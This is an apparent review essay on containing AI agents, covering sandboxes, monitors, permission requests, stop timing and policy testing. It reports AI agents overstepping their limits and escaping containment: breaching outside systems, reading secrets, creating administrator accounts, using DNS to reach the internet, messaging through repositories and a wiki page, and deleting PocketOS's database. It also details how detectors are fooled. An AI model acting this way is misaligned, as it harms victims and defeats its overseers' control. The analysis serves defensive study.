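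OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual-machine sandboxes. It has put one layer of network controls at the sandbox and a separate one around the wider group of machines, so an agent that gets past the first still faces the second. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services. Control Room adds a stop at the model itself.

### Anthropic's open test environments

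After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models reached the internet from an outside partner's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner had left the connection open.

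The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It also withdrew part of its first explanation, given in July, which had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Its later assessment still cited the misconfiguration but added that the models had been reckless and had explained away signs that their targets were real.

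Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Monitoring did not make up for this, because Anthropic watched its internal coding agents but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. The largest gap in monitoring was in outside evaluations. A random 5% sample, like the one OpenAI uses, would have had about a one in four chance of including any of the six runs.

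OpenAI had a similar gap because its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding rather than research work. Both companies had monitored the agents they expected to need watching.

### Design failures and configuration failures

Anthropic's incidents began with a configuration failure that left open an environment designed to be closed. Attempting one connection before each run would have exposed the mistake. Toyoda and colleagues' software does something similar, starting a test only after an attempt has been refused. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm the isolation before every evaluation. It also wants the model under test to search for weaknesses first, under close supervision and without internet access.

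That connection test would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's environment refused direct connections as intended. The main failure was a design decision to trust a service that agents could reach and that could reach further than they could. Software flaws made the service exploitable, but fixing the first ones helped for only a few days. A design failure calls for a second barrier that holds when the first fails, or for removing the connection altogether.

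A gateway that misses a background process also has a design flaw, because it would miss the process even if installed perfectly. ActPlane's missing hook is easier to fix because ActPlane is positioned to make the check and its developers can add the hook. But an operator who reads only ActPlane's log would not know the message had been sent.

### A test that could settle the placement question

Extending the comparison by Toyoda and colleagues to all 15 paths could settle much of the dispute. It would need to test Tether, monitors around virtual machines, and the combinations that look promising on the same actions. For each path, the test should include a harmful action and a legitimate one that resembles it. A check in the operating-system kernel might then score well on coverage but badly on false alarms, which the present test can't show.

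The sensor should sit outside any machine the agent might take over. A capable agent should have time to look for routes that aren't on the list, since testing only the listed routes can't show what the list left out. Operators would also need to know how often real agents use each path and how much damage each could do, because missing one path that carries every payment matters far more than missing five that an agent's job never requires.

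If harness checks, operating-system kernel hooks and a network block together stopped the harmful actions with few false alarms, there would be little reason to argue for putting the checks in only one place. If a monitor around a virtual machine did nearly as well on its own, it would be the simpler choice for coding agents.

The shop can test this in an afternoon. Someone can log in to the refund agent's machine, write a short script that sends a $1 refund directly to a test copy of the payment system, and see whether it goes through.

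## Can a harmful action be told from legitimate work?

Suppose the script fails to send the $1 refund, so the shop knows that refunds can't bypass the policy kernel. The kernel still has to allow the right ones. Sometimes a harmful action is easy to tell from legitimate work. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, JetStream Security's co-founder gives the example of an agent that schedules flights but tries to order computers. A list of permitted tools would stop the order, and a behavioural baseline would flag it.

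Other cases are harder. If a customer falsely reports a broken lamp, the agent can issue the refund without breaking any rule, so rules tend to miss the false claim. Baselines tend to raise a false alarm when a product recall brings 200 proper refunds in an afternoon.

Harm can also come from a series of ordinary steps, as when the agent copies the customer table into the accountant's weekly report. Rules that check each call separately miss this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, which included both this kind and more obvious ones.

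### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing authority it properly holds. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a compiler there could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own folder, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

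The compiler had authority from both its owner and the user, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy proposed using a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The compiler would then write its debugging output using a token from the user, who had none for the billing file. The shop could similarly give the refund agent a token for the order of the customer who wrote, instead of letting it enter any order number.

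In case A, the refund agent is a confused deputy: it has legitimate access to customer records but uses that access for an attacker. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* explains why agents make this problem worse. Their decisions vary with the prompt, and the attacker's request can arrive inside any document they read. Their authority is also spread across people, sub-agents and services. An agent allowed only to summarise invoices might pass a planted payment request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit. The payment service would then receive a valid credential and pay.

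Common software does little to prevent this by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three let developers limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a call, such as the account to pay, are authorised. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain carried out a call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker. A gate with a list of approved accounts refused the same call.

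The gate works because the operator knows the right accounts in advance. No such list exists for broken lamps, and the right answer can also change with the task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an assistant that is allowed to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, but leaks a secret if it adds a password-reset code to the reply. The assistant therefore needs a separate policy for each task on what it may release.

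Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary copy that follows the same plan but ignores instructions in anything it reads. Information that an attacker can get only from the real agent counts as a leak. This definition needs no separate release policy, but the plan must be fixed before the agent reads untrusted text. It also allows some unauthorised actions. For example, if a planted instruction makes the assistant send the calendar, this does not count as a leak, because the attacker could have got the calendar by requesting a meeting.

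### How well people and models write rules

Better rules would prevent some of these errors, but probably not most. The policy engine *Sapien* (2026) blocked 64.6% of attacks in a test where the attacker used tools that the user's task also needed, compared with 32.4% for a list of permitted tools. The calculation assumed that a hijacked agent would do anything the policy allowed. In 84% of the attacks that got through, telling harmful from benign behaviour required judging meaning, usually that of the contents of a file or message. Needlessly loose policies accounted for the other 16%, and for only 1.8% of the attacks that got through on AgentDojo.

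Those results come from a system designed for writing policies. A language model that writes rules in one attempt can do much worse. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found that 62.5% of the policies meant to deny something were wrong in meaning, although their syntax could be valid. When a policy applied only to the owner of a record, the model left that condition out 60% of the time. At the shop, this error would turn "refund the customer's own order" into "refund any order". These figures are for a simple baseline that the paper's own method was meant to improve on, so they are probably near the bad end of the range.

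Learning rules from ordinary runs doesn't remove the difficulty. *AgentGuardian* (2026) learns them during a trial period and still describes automatic policy generation as the main bottleneck.

People tend to avoid the decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in a session of about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the participants had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. Another group, of 35 people, first set four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private information.

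The rule-writers blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, while the group that decided on each action blocked 60%. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, and no real money was at stake.

Yan also tested whether a model could apply such rules to unfamiliar tools by reading their descriptions. When Yan simulated a ban on each type of action, the model missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Many of the tools were deliberately ambiguous, so ordinary ones should be easier to judge.

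Software developers often write rules that permit almost anything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run any script. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report the same habit among OpenAI's own staff and blame frustration with constant requests for permission. Strict controls can therefore lead developers to write loose rules. Tether's false alarms and the tasks that agents lost under Kairos suggest that stricter controls would add to the pressure to do so.

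### Approving without reading

Many policies escalate doubtful actions to a person, which helps only if the person examines them. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence that users approve them without examining them.

Anthropic's experiment is more informative. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the reviewer, but these facts seem unlikely to explain the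 whole gap.

In a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that only 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. Another cause was requests that showed a command but not its effect, such as the command to run a script but not what the script would do.

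Better requests do help. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four designs.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
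| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Stating the consequence did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two designs.

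The best design also took a median of 33 seconds per decision, about twice as long as the short description. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 agent actions, 720 needed permission to leave the sandbox. At 33 seconds each, a person would need more than six and a half hours to review them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused 7, and after 4 of the refusals the agent continued by a safer route.

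*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that such a reviewer is often the only alternative commercial agents offer to frequent permission requests, and that users may have little or no control over it. The reviewer also has to infer what the user wanted. In a test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

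### A thousand false alarms

A baseline doesn't need to infer consent, but it has to search for rare events. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed in 2000 why that is difficult. The chance that an alarm is right depends on how common harm is, as well as on the quality of the detector:

P(harm | alarm) = P(harm) × d / [P(harm) × d + (1 − P(harm)) × f]

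Here d is the detection rate, the share of harmful actions that raise an alarm, and f is the false-alarm rate.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A detector that catches 99% of harmful actions raises 9.9 true alarms a day on average. If it flags 0.1% of legitimate actions, it also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so about 1% of its alarms point to harmful actions.

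| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

The detection rate matters much less. If the detector in the last row caught only 70% of harmful actions, 41% of its alarms would still be right.

Axelsson's example was a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Drawing on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, he argued that most people would lose faith in a system long before half its alarms were false. They might then ignore the alarms even if there were few enough to check.

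The shop is in that position. If its refund agent takes 300 actions a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 110 false alarms a year, or one every three or four days. Someone could easily check them all. But if there is only one real problem a year, its alarm will be mixed in with about 110 false ones, and by then the staff may have stopped checking.

### Whole runs, combined signals and milder responses

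An operator can improve these odds by scoring whole runs instead of single actions. Suppose the million actions belong to 10,000 runs of 100 actions, and the ten harmful actions fall in ten different runs, so one run in 1,000 is harmful. A detector that catches 99% of harmful runs and flags 0.1% of ordinary ones raises about ten true alarms and ten false ones. Scoring single actions required a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 to get the same even split.

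The detector has to judge the run as a whole, though. If it flags a run whenever any one action looks odd, an ordinary run of 100 actions has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, chance of a false alarm, which would mean about 950 a day.

Another option is to raise an alarm only when two detectors agree. If each catches 99% of harmful actions and flags 0.1% of legitimate ones, and their errors are independent, about one false alarm a day remains alongside 9.8 true ones. In practice, however, signals often produce errors together. A product recall, for example, raises the number of both refunds and refused calls. If the second detector repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms, 100 false alarms a day remain and only 9% of alarms are correct.

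A second check that uses the same evidence as the first can remove most false alarms, but it can also let more harmful actions through. In Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a quick filter that leans towards blocking flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. A slower stage then reasoned about the flagged calls and reduced the rate to 0.4%, removing about 95% of the false alarms. On 52 real cases of agents going too far, it also cleared about 11% of those the filter had caught, which raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

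Even a rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 wrong refusals in a million actions. Anthropic can tolerate this because a refusal doesn't end the session. The agent receives the reason and usually finds another way on its next try. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system brings in a person.

The shop's earlier cost figures lead to the same conclusion. Throttling the refund agent is worthwhile above a 0.1% chance of trouble, so an alarm that is right 1% of the time justifies it. Human approval has a threshold of 1%, so it about breaks even, and a full stop is not justified because its threshold is 9%. The estimate for human approval is also generous, because it assumes that the person reviewing the refunds stays attentive through all the false alarms.

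### How detectors perform on agent runs

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that examine agents' recorded actions. In the tests that mixed normal and bad runs, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the runs. About half the test runs for TraceAegis were abnormal, for example, so its high F1 scores don't show what share of its alarms would be correct in an organisation where attacks are rare.

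Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests and calculated what would happen if attackers hijacked 2% of runs. They trained on *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic runs. The table adds the benchmark's own simple baseline and *DriftNet* (2026), a neural network also tested on *AgentDrift*. The last column for those two is a rough calculation from their published error rates. AlignmentCheck is a prompt released by Meta that has a language model judge whether each action serves the user's request.

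| Detector | Test data | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that would be right at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentDrift*'s simple baseline | AgentDrift | 55.4% | 10.5% | About 10% |
| Logistic regression on tool counts and behaviour | AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Model of the order of calls | AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| *DriftNet* | AgentDrift | 98.5% | 1.5% | About 58% |
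| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |

DriftNet's result looks far better than the rest, with only 26 errors in 1,722 test runs. The test tasks were new to it, but the tools and the attack generator were the same as in training. If only one run in 1,000 were hijacked, about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

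The trained detectors failed when the data really were new. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt DriftNet's design, trained it on AgentDrift and tested it on AgentDojo. They measured how often a detector ranks a hijacked run as more suspicious than a normal one, where 50% is chance. The rebuilt version scored 99.8% on AgentDrift and 48.1% on AgentDojo. No detector trained on AgentDrift scored above 52% on AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck, trained on neither benchmark, scored 93% on AgentDojo, although Meta had evaluated its prompt there and may have refined it on the results.

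The trained detectors seem to have learned patterns left by the way the benchmark was made. The string "2026" appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's benign training runs and 5% of the attacked ones. Some detectors also relied on the length of tool results, which an attacker can change. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each planted text, the logistic regression's detection rate fell from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the longer text would still hijack an agent.

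New tools can also cause false alarms. When every tool name was hidden, the call-order model's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Training the model with some names randomly hidden kept the rate at about 7% or less. An organisation that adds a tool should therefore expect a burst of false alarms unless its detector has had similar training.

These results count against an off-the-shelf general detector, but less against a baseline built from one refund agent's own logs. Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors on labelled attacks across several kinds of work. They didn't test a narrow agent against its own history, or an agent that goes wrong without an attacker, as in case B.

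### Records from real companies

Shared records of agents doing real work would settle much of this dispute. TechRadar's opinion article points out that only the companies using agents can see what the agents' actions did internally, and urges those companies to publish near misses.

Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000 would take records of about 300,000 legitimate actions with no false alarms. The AgentDojo tests had 392 benign runs, and Anthropic's sample of ordinary work had 10,000 actions. Harmful examples are scarcer. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

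Each run should include the user's original request, the full tool calls, and a note from the user on which actions they would have approved. Without that note, researchers would have to guess what the user had consented to, and Anthropic's reviewer made most of its mistakes on consent. The records should cover recalls, new tools and changes of model, since these make legitimate work look strange. They should also mark where harm begins and ends. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives an example in which the agent commits to a harmful goal at message 25 and carries it out at message 68. A detector that raises the alarm at message 25 should get credit, even though no harm has been done yet.

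Many companies would be unwilling to share such records because they contain customer data. They could instead run the same detectors and policies on their own logs and publish the counts, broken down by type of incident. If detectors flagged fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary runs at companies they had never been tuned for, and still caught most incidents, operators could reasonably let them stop agents automatically. The counts would also show how many real incidents a rule written beforehand would have blocked, and whether Sapien's 84% holds outside a benchmark.

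## Does the stop come before the damage?

Even a detector with no false alarms would not protect the shop if it raised the alarm after the money had gone. Baselines, circuit breakers and quarantine all depend on a person or system stopping the agent in time, and a short calculation shows how long they have.

### Counting the exposed actions

An action is exposed if the agent can take it after it starts to misbehave and before the stop takes hold. The number of exposed actions is

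E = r × n × (D + J + S)

where r is how many actions each agent takes per second, n is the number of agents, D is the time needed to detect the problem, J the time to decide on a stop and S the time to enforce it.

Control Room, OpenAI's central off switch for research jobs, stops a job within 35 seconds of the order, so an agent that acts once a second can take at most 35 actions in that time. But someone has to give the order first, and in August 2026 OpenAI set a target of 30 minutes for alerting its staff and gave them another 30 to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity.

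| Stage | Time allowed | Actions exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Alert staff | 30 minutes | 1,800 |
| Rule out a false alarm | 30 minutes | 1,800 |
| Enforce the stop | 35 seconds | 35 |
| Total | 1 hour 35 seconds | 3,635 |

Cutting Control Room's delay to zero would remove only 1% of the total.

The real figure could be higher, because the first 30 minutes are counted from when the monitors flag the activity. The agent may have started long before that, particularly if it left its intentions out of its written reasoning.

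The number of actions also grows with the number of agents. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and at one action a second each, they could have taken about 2.5 million actions in an hour. Agents can also leave scripts that act for them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack, one such script ran on Hugging Face's servers and fetched new commands every five seconds.

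Most exposed actions do no harm, so the shop needs to know how much the worst ones would cost. If the refund agent in case B issues 50 refunds an hour at $499 each, an hour's delay costs $24,950. The shop's cap of 20 refunds an hour would cut that to $9,980 without the need for an alert or a decision.

### Two stops that came hours late

On 19 July 2026, six days after the Hugging Face breach ended, agents in another OpenAI evaluation were attacking the company's research systems, and OpenAI's report gives the times.

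| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool flags unusual account activity | 0 |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents gain administrator control of a machine | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the evaluation | 5 h 34 min |

If the August rule had applied to this alert, the 30 minutes for ruling out a false alarm would have ended at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. Those secrets included credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so a slow response might also have left the company unable to see what happened next.

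The damage also outlasted the runs. Staff deleted the new administrator account at 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after they began stopping the evaluation. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to exchange messages.

An earlier alert shows that damage can also happen when staff see a warning but decide not to act. On 27 June, the security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. The agents kept control of a shared service until it broke down a week later. A faster alarm would not have helped, but the August rule might have, because it requires a pause unless staff can show that the alarm is false. Even under that rule, staff might have argued that scanning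 a network is normal in a hacking test.

The next failure came after OpenAI had introduced these rules, in the training run of 20 September, when the model used DNS queries to reach an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. At one action a second, a model could take about 9,000 more actions in that time.

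NDTV quotes OpenAI's explanation that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff may have assumed that if a run was still going, the system had judged it safe to continue. An operator could prevent this by requiring whoever acknowledges an alert to record either a decision to stop the run or a reason for letting it continue.

The agent did little harm, and a prompt stop might not have prevented it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent first asked the chatbot for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions once it had the answer. Its script allowed 19 seconds for each reply. Waiting for all 18 would have taken less than six minutes, so the agent may have finished before the alert arrived.

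### How long outside victims waited

A company that stops its own agent may still leave a victim unaware that anything happened. The opinion article in TechRadar by Mitiga's co-founder collects three delays:

- One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and it went undetected for 72 days.
- OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after an agent breached a government system.
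- Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that a model took over a wiki page so that agents could exchange messages there. According to the article, OpenAI kept this quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack.

These delays matter for containment because only the victim can revoke some of the access an agent has gained. Evidence can also be lost, because many organisations keep logs for 90 days, according to the Mitiga co-founder. With 90-day logs, Australia would have had six days left to save the records of the breach itself, and the companies in Google's case might have had none. A victim therefore needs its own detection, as Hugging Face had.

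### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental companies. Its coding agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.

Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes how the agent ran into a problem with its credentials, searched local files for another way in and found a token with very broad permissions. It used the token to tell Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, to delete a storage volume, and Railway's system did so without asking for confirmation.

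The volume held the live database. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote that the single request destroyed the database and all volume-level backups in nine seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* notes that Railway's system wiped the backups along with the original. Railway later said it had recovered the data.

This incident scores very low on the exposure formula, since one agent acting once a second takes only nine actions in nine seconds. The deletion needed just one request. The September run had about a thousand times the exposure but did far less harm. Control Room's 35-second stop would have taken almost four times as long as the deletion, so it would have come too late even if somebody had ordered it the moment the deletion began.

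### Actions that a stop can't reach

A stop can prevent harm only if the harm takes longer to become permanent than the operator takes to respond. For the refund agent, with an hour's response, that gives:

| Action | How long the shop can undo it | Is an hour soon enough? | Control needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a reply | Until a person sends it | Yes | None |
| Refund held for a day | One day | Yes | A cap, so that staff can review the queue |
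| Refund paid at once | Possibly not at all | No | A check against the order, and a cap |
| Email with customer data | Not at all | No | A check, or a hold until a person approves |
| Deleting the order database | Seconds, if the backups go too | No | A ban, and backups the agent can't reach |

A strong argument for the policy kernel is that it can block a deletion before it runs. A cap works for losses that build up in small amounts, and a hold works when the kernel can't yet determine whether to allow an action. After the incident, Railway added a delay before deletions take effect, which is a simple form of hold.

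The delay before a deletion has to be longer than the response time, and somebody has to know that the deletion is pending. The database works normally until it is deleted, so nobody would notice a problem by using it. The hosting company should therefore notify the owner through a channel the agent can't read or alter.

Michael Vallas of Goldilock Secure, a security company that sells isolation technology, argues in Professional Security that an agent may reach the backups before an alert gets through review. He wants security software to physically disconnect important systems from the network as soon as it flags an agent. At PocketOS, the software would have had to recognise the deletion and cut the connection within nine seconds. He also proposes backups that no software command can reach, which would have protected PocketOS's data even if nothing had detected the deletion.

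### Who should decide to stop an agent

When harm builds up more slowly, the operator can let software stop the agent or wait for a person to review it. MuleSoft chose to wait, so a flagged agent keeps running until the review is done.

MuleSoft's default settings could make the wait longer, because after one alert the software sends no repeat for the same agent, type of problem and verdict for an hour. If the reviewer misses the first alert, an agent acting once a second can take 3,600 more actions before another arrives. Operators can reduce the interval to a minute, but they would then receive many more messages.

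MuleSoft also says that staff can undo a wrong quarantine in seconds. That seems a better argument for stopping the agent first and reviewing it afterwards, because a mistake would cost little. Adding review time and repair costs to the earlier formula for stopping an agent shows when this pays. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, h the hourly loss from a misbehaving agent, c the hourly cost of pausing a healthy one, w the hours until a person reviews the alarm, and F the cost of sorting out interrupted work. Pausing first is worthwhile if

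p × h × w > (1 − p) × (c × w + F)

Suppose the agent could lose $10,000 an hour and a pause costs $100 an hour. If interrupted work costs nothing to repair, pausing before the review saves money on average when p, the probability that the alarm is real, is above about 1%, however long the review takes. If repairs cost $200, the threshold is about 3% for a one-hour review but only about 1.2% when nobody reviews the alarm for eight hours overnight. An automatic pause is therefore most useful when nobody is on duty.

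This assumes that the reviewer decides correctly, that the pause prevents the whole loss, and that enough of the detector's alarms are real. If only 1% are real, as in the earlier example of a company with a million agent actions a day, pausing first is not worthwhile once repairs cost anything.

OpenAI already lets its monitors stop research jobs and pause sessions that a user can then resume. According to its technical report, it is also working on a way to end an evaluation if the staff it pages don't respond within a short time. That design seems the most sensible for serious alerts, because staff can prevent a mistaken stop, but the run still ends without a long delay if nobody responds. It still needs an independent check that the run has ended, since the September stop failed in software.

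### False trips and deliberate ones

An automatic stop can interrupt work at a bad moment. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer and marks the order as refunded two seconds later, in a job that takes 60 seconds. A stop at a random moment in the job has a 1 in 30 chance of falling between the two steps. With 110 false alarms a year, about four orders would be refunded but not marked, and the restarted agent might refund them again. The payment service can prevent this by refusing a second refund with the same order number.

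Restarting can cause damage too, as OpenAI found when a breaker released a queue of outdated changes all at once. A justified stop may also have to cover much more than one agent. After the September escape, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

Attackers can also set off a stop on purpose, as they could with the limit on refused calls. MuleSoft's software can flag prompt injection attempts, and if each flag quarantined the agent automatically, one email with planted instructions would close the refund desk even if the model ignored the instructions. At $1,000 a day, a daily email would cost the shop $30,000 a month, twice what a thief could take by staying just under its daily refund limit. MuleSoft's human review prevents this but slows the response to real attacks.

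The shop can avoid most of that trade-off by basing automatic stops on what the agent does, not on what it reads. An email with hidden text would go into quarantine while the agent kept running. The agent would stop only if it tried to act on the text, for example by exporting the customer table. An attacker would then have to hijack the model to close the desk, and closing it would be the right response.

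Limiting how much one alarm can stop also helps. Software might pause a single refund agent, while pausing all five would need a person's approval. Vallas accepts that a business never wants to switch off its most vital service, and would do so only if letting the attack finish would cost more than an hour or a day offline. Someone who knows the business should make that judgement, ideally before an alarm sounds.

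### Timing data that would settle the dispute

The evidence on timing consists of a few incidents and a set of targets. To improve it, operators could publish seven timestamps for each incident: the first harmful action, the first flag, the alert, the acknowledgement, the decision, the stop order and the last effect of anything the agent started. They should also publish how many actions the agent took between each of these, since one action a second is only a convenient assumption.

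An average stopping time would hide the slowest cases. If nine alerts in ten lead to a stop in 5 minutes and the tenth takes two and a half hours, the average is 19.5 minutes, but the tenth accounts for 77% of the exposure. Operators should therefore report the slowest cases and separate nights and weekends from working hours.

They would also need to record when the harm became permanent. At Hugging Face, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running commands on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines. A response within an hour could have prevented much of that. If most incidents develop this slowly, fast detection and quarantine could prevent much of the harm. If most resemble PocketOS, the money for a faster alarm would be better spent on a rule against deletions and a backup the agent can't touch.

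## What attack tests and shutdown drills can prove

A backup protects the shop only if the agent can't touch it, and the shop won't know whether it can until somebody tests it. The shop's rules, detectors and breakers need checking too. People who build such controls disagree about which evidence to trust most. Some favour mathematical proofs, and others favour live tests of the real system with all its mistakes.

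### Checking the policy kernel

The cheapest evidence is a list of requests with the correct verdict for each. For the shop's Cedar policy, the list might begin like this:

| Test request | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Refund $38 on an order that cost $38 | Allow |
| Refund the same order again | Refuse |
| Refund $39 on an order that cost $38 | Refuse |
| Refund $499 on an order that cost $600 | Allow |
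| Refund $500 on an order that cost $600 | Refuse |
| Reply to the customer who wrote, with an attachment | Refuse |
| Export the customer table | Refuse |

The shop can check whether its tests cover every rule by deleting one rule at a time and running the tests again. If it deletes the ban on attachments and every test still passes, no test covers that ban. A test that does cover it would try to send an attachment to the customer who wrote in. Trying to email the customer table to an outsider wouldn't expose the gap, because the rule about recipients would block the email anyway.

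This list also misses an error in the refund rule. The rule requires an amount below $500 and no higher than the price paid, and a refund of −$38 meets both conditions. Few people would think to test a negative refund. A solver such as Z3, which Dobrin and Chmiel used on their kernel, can check every amount at once. Someone still has to specify what to check, in this case whether the policy ever permits a refund of zero or less. The solver would then return an example. Once the shop has added a minimum, the solver can prove that the policy no longer permits such refunds.

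Correct rules don't help if the running system doesn't apply them. The shop can check this with a probe, a harmless action that the policy must refuse. Before each start, a script on the agent's machine could request a $1 refund for a nonexistent order. The agent would start only if the kernel had logged a refusal and the payment service had no record of a refund. The comparison of enforcement products by Toyoda and colleagues used a similar check. The shop should also send a request that the kernel must allow, because a broken network connection would also stop the forbidden refund.

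### How AgentDojo measures attacks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark behind many of the attack figures for agent defences, tests whole agents against attackers in four simulated workplaces. Each workplace has its own tools, ordinary user tasks and attacker goals, and the benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attack cases |
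|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
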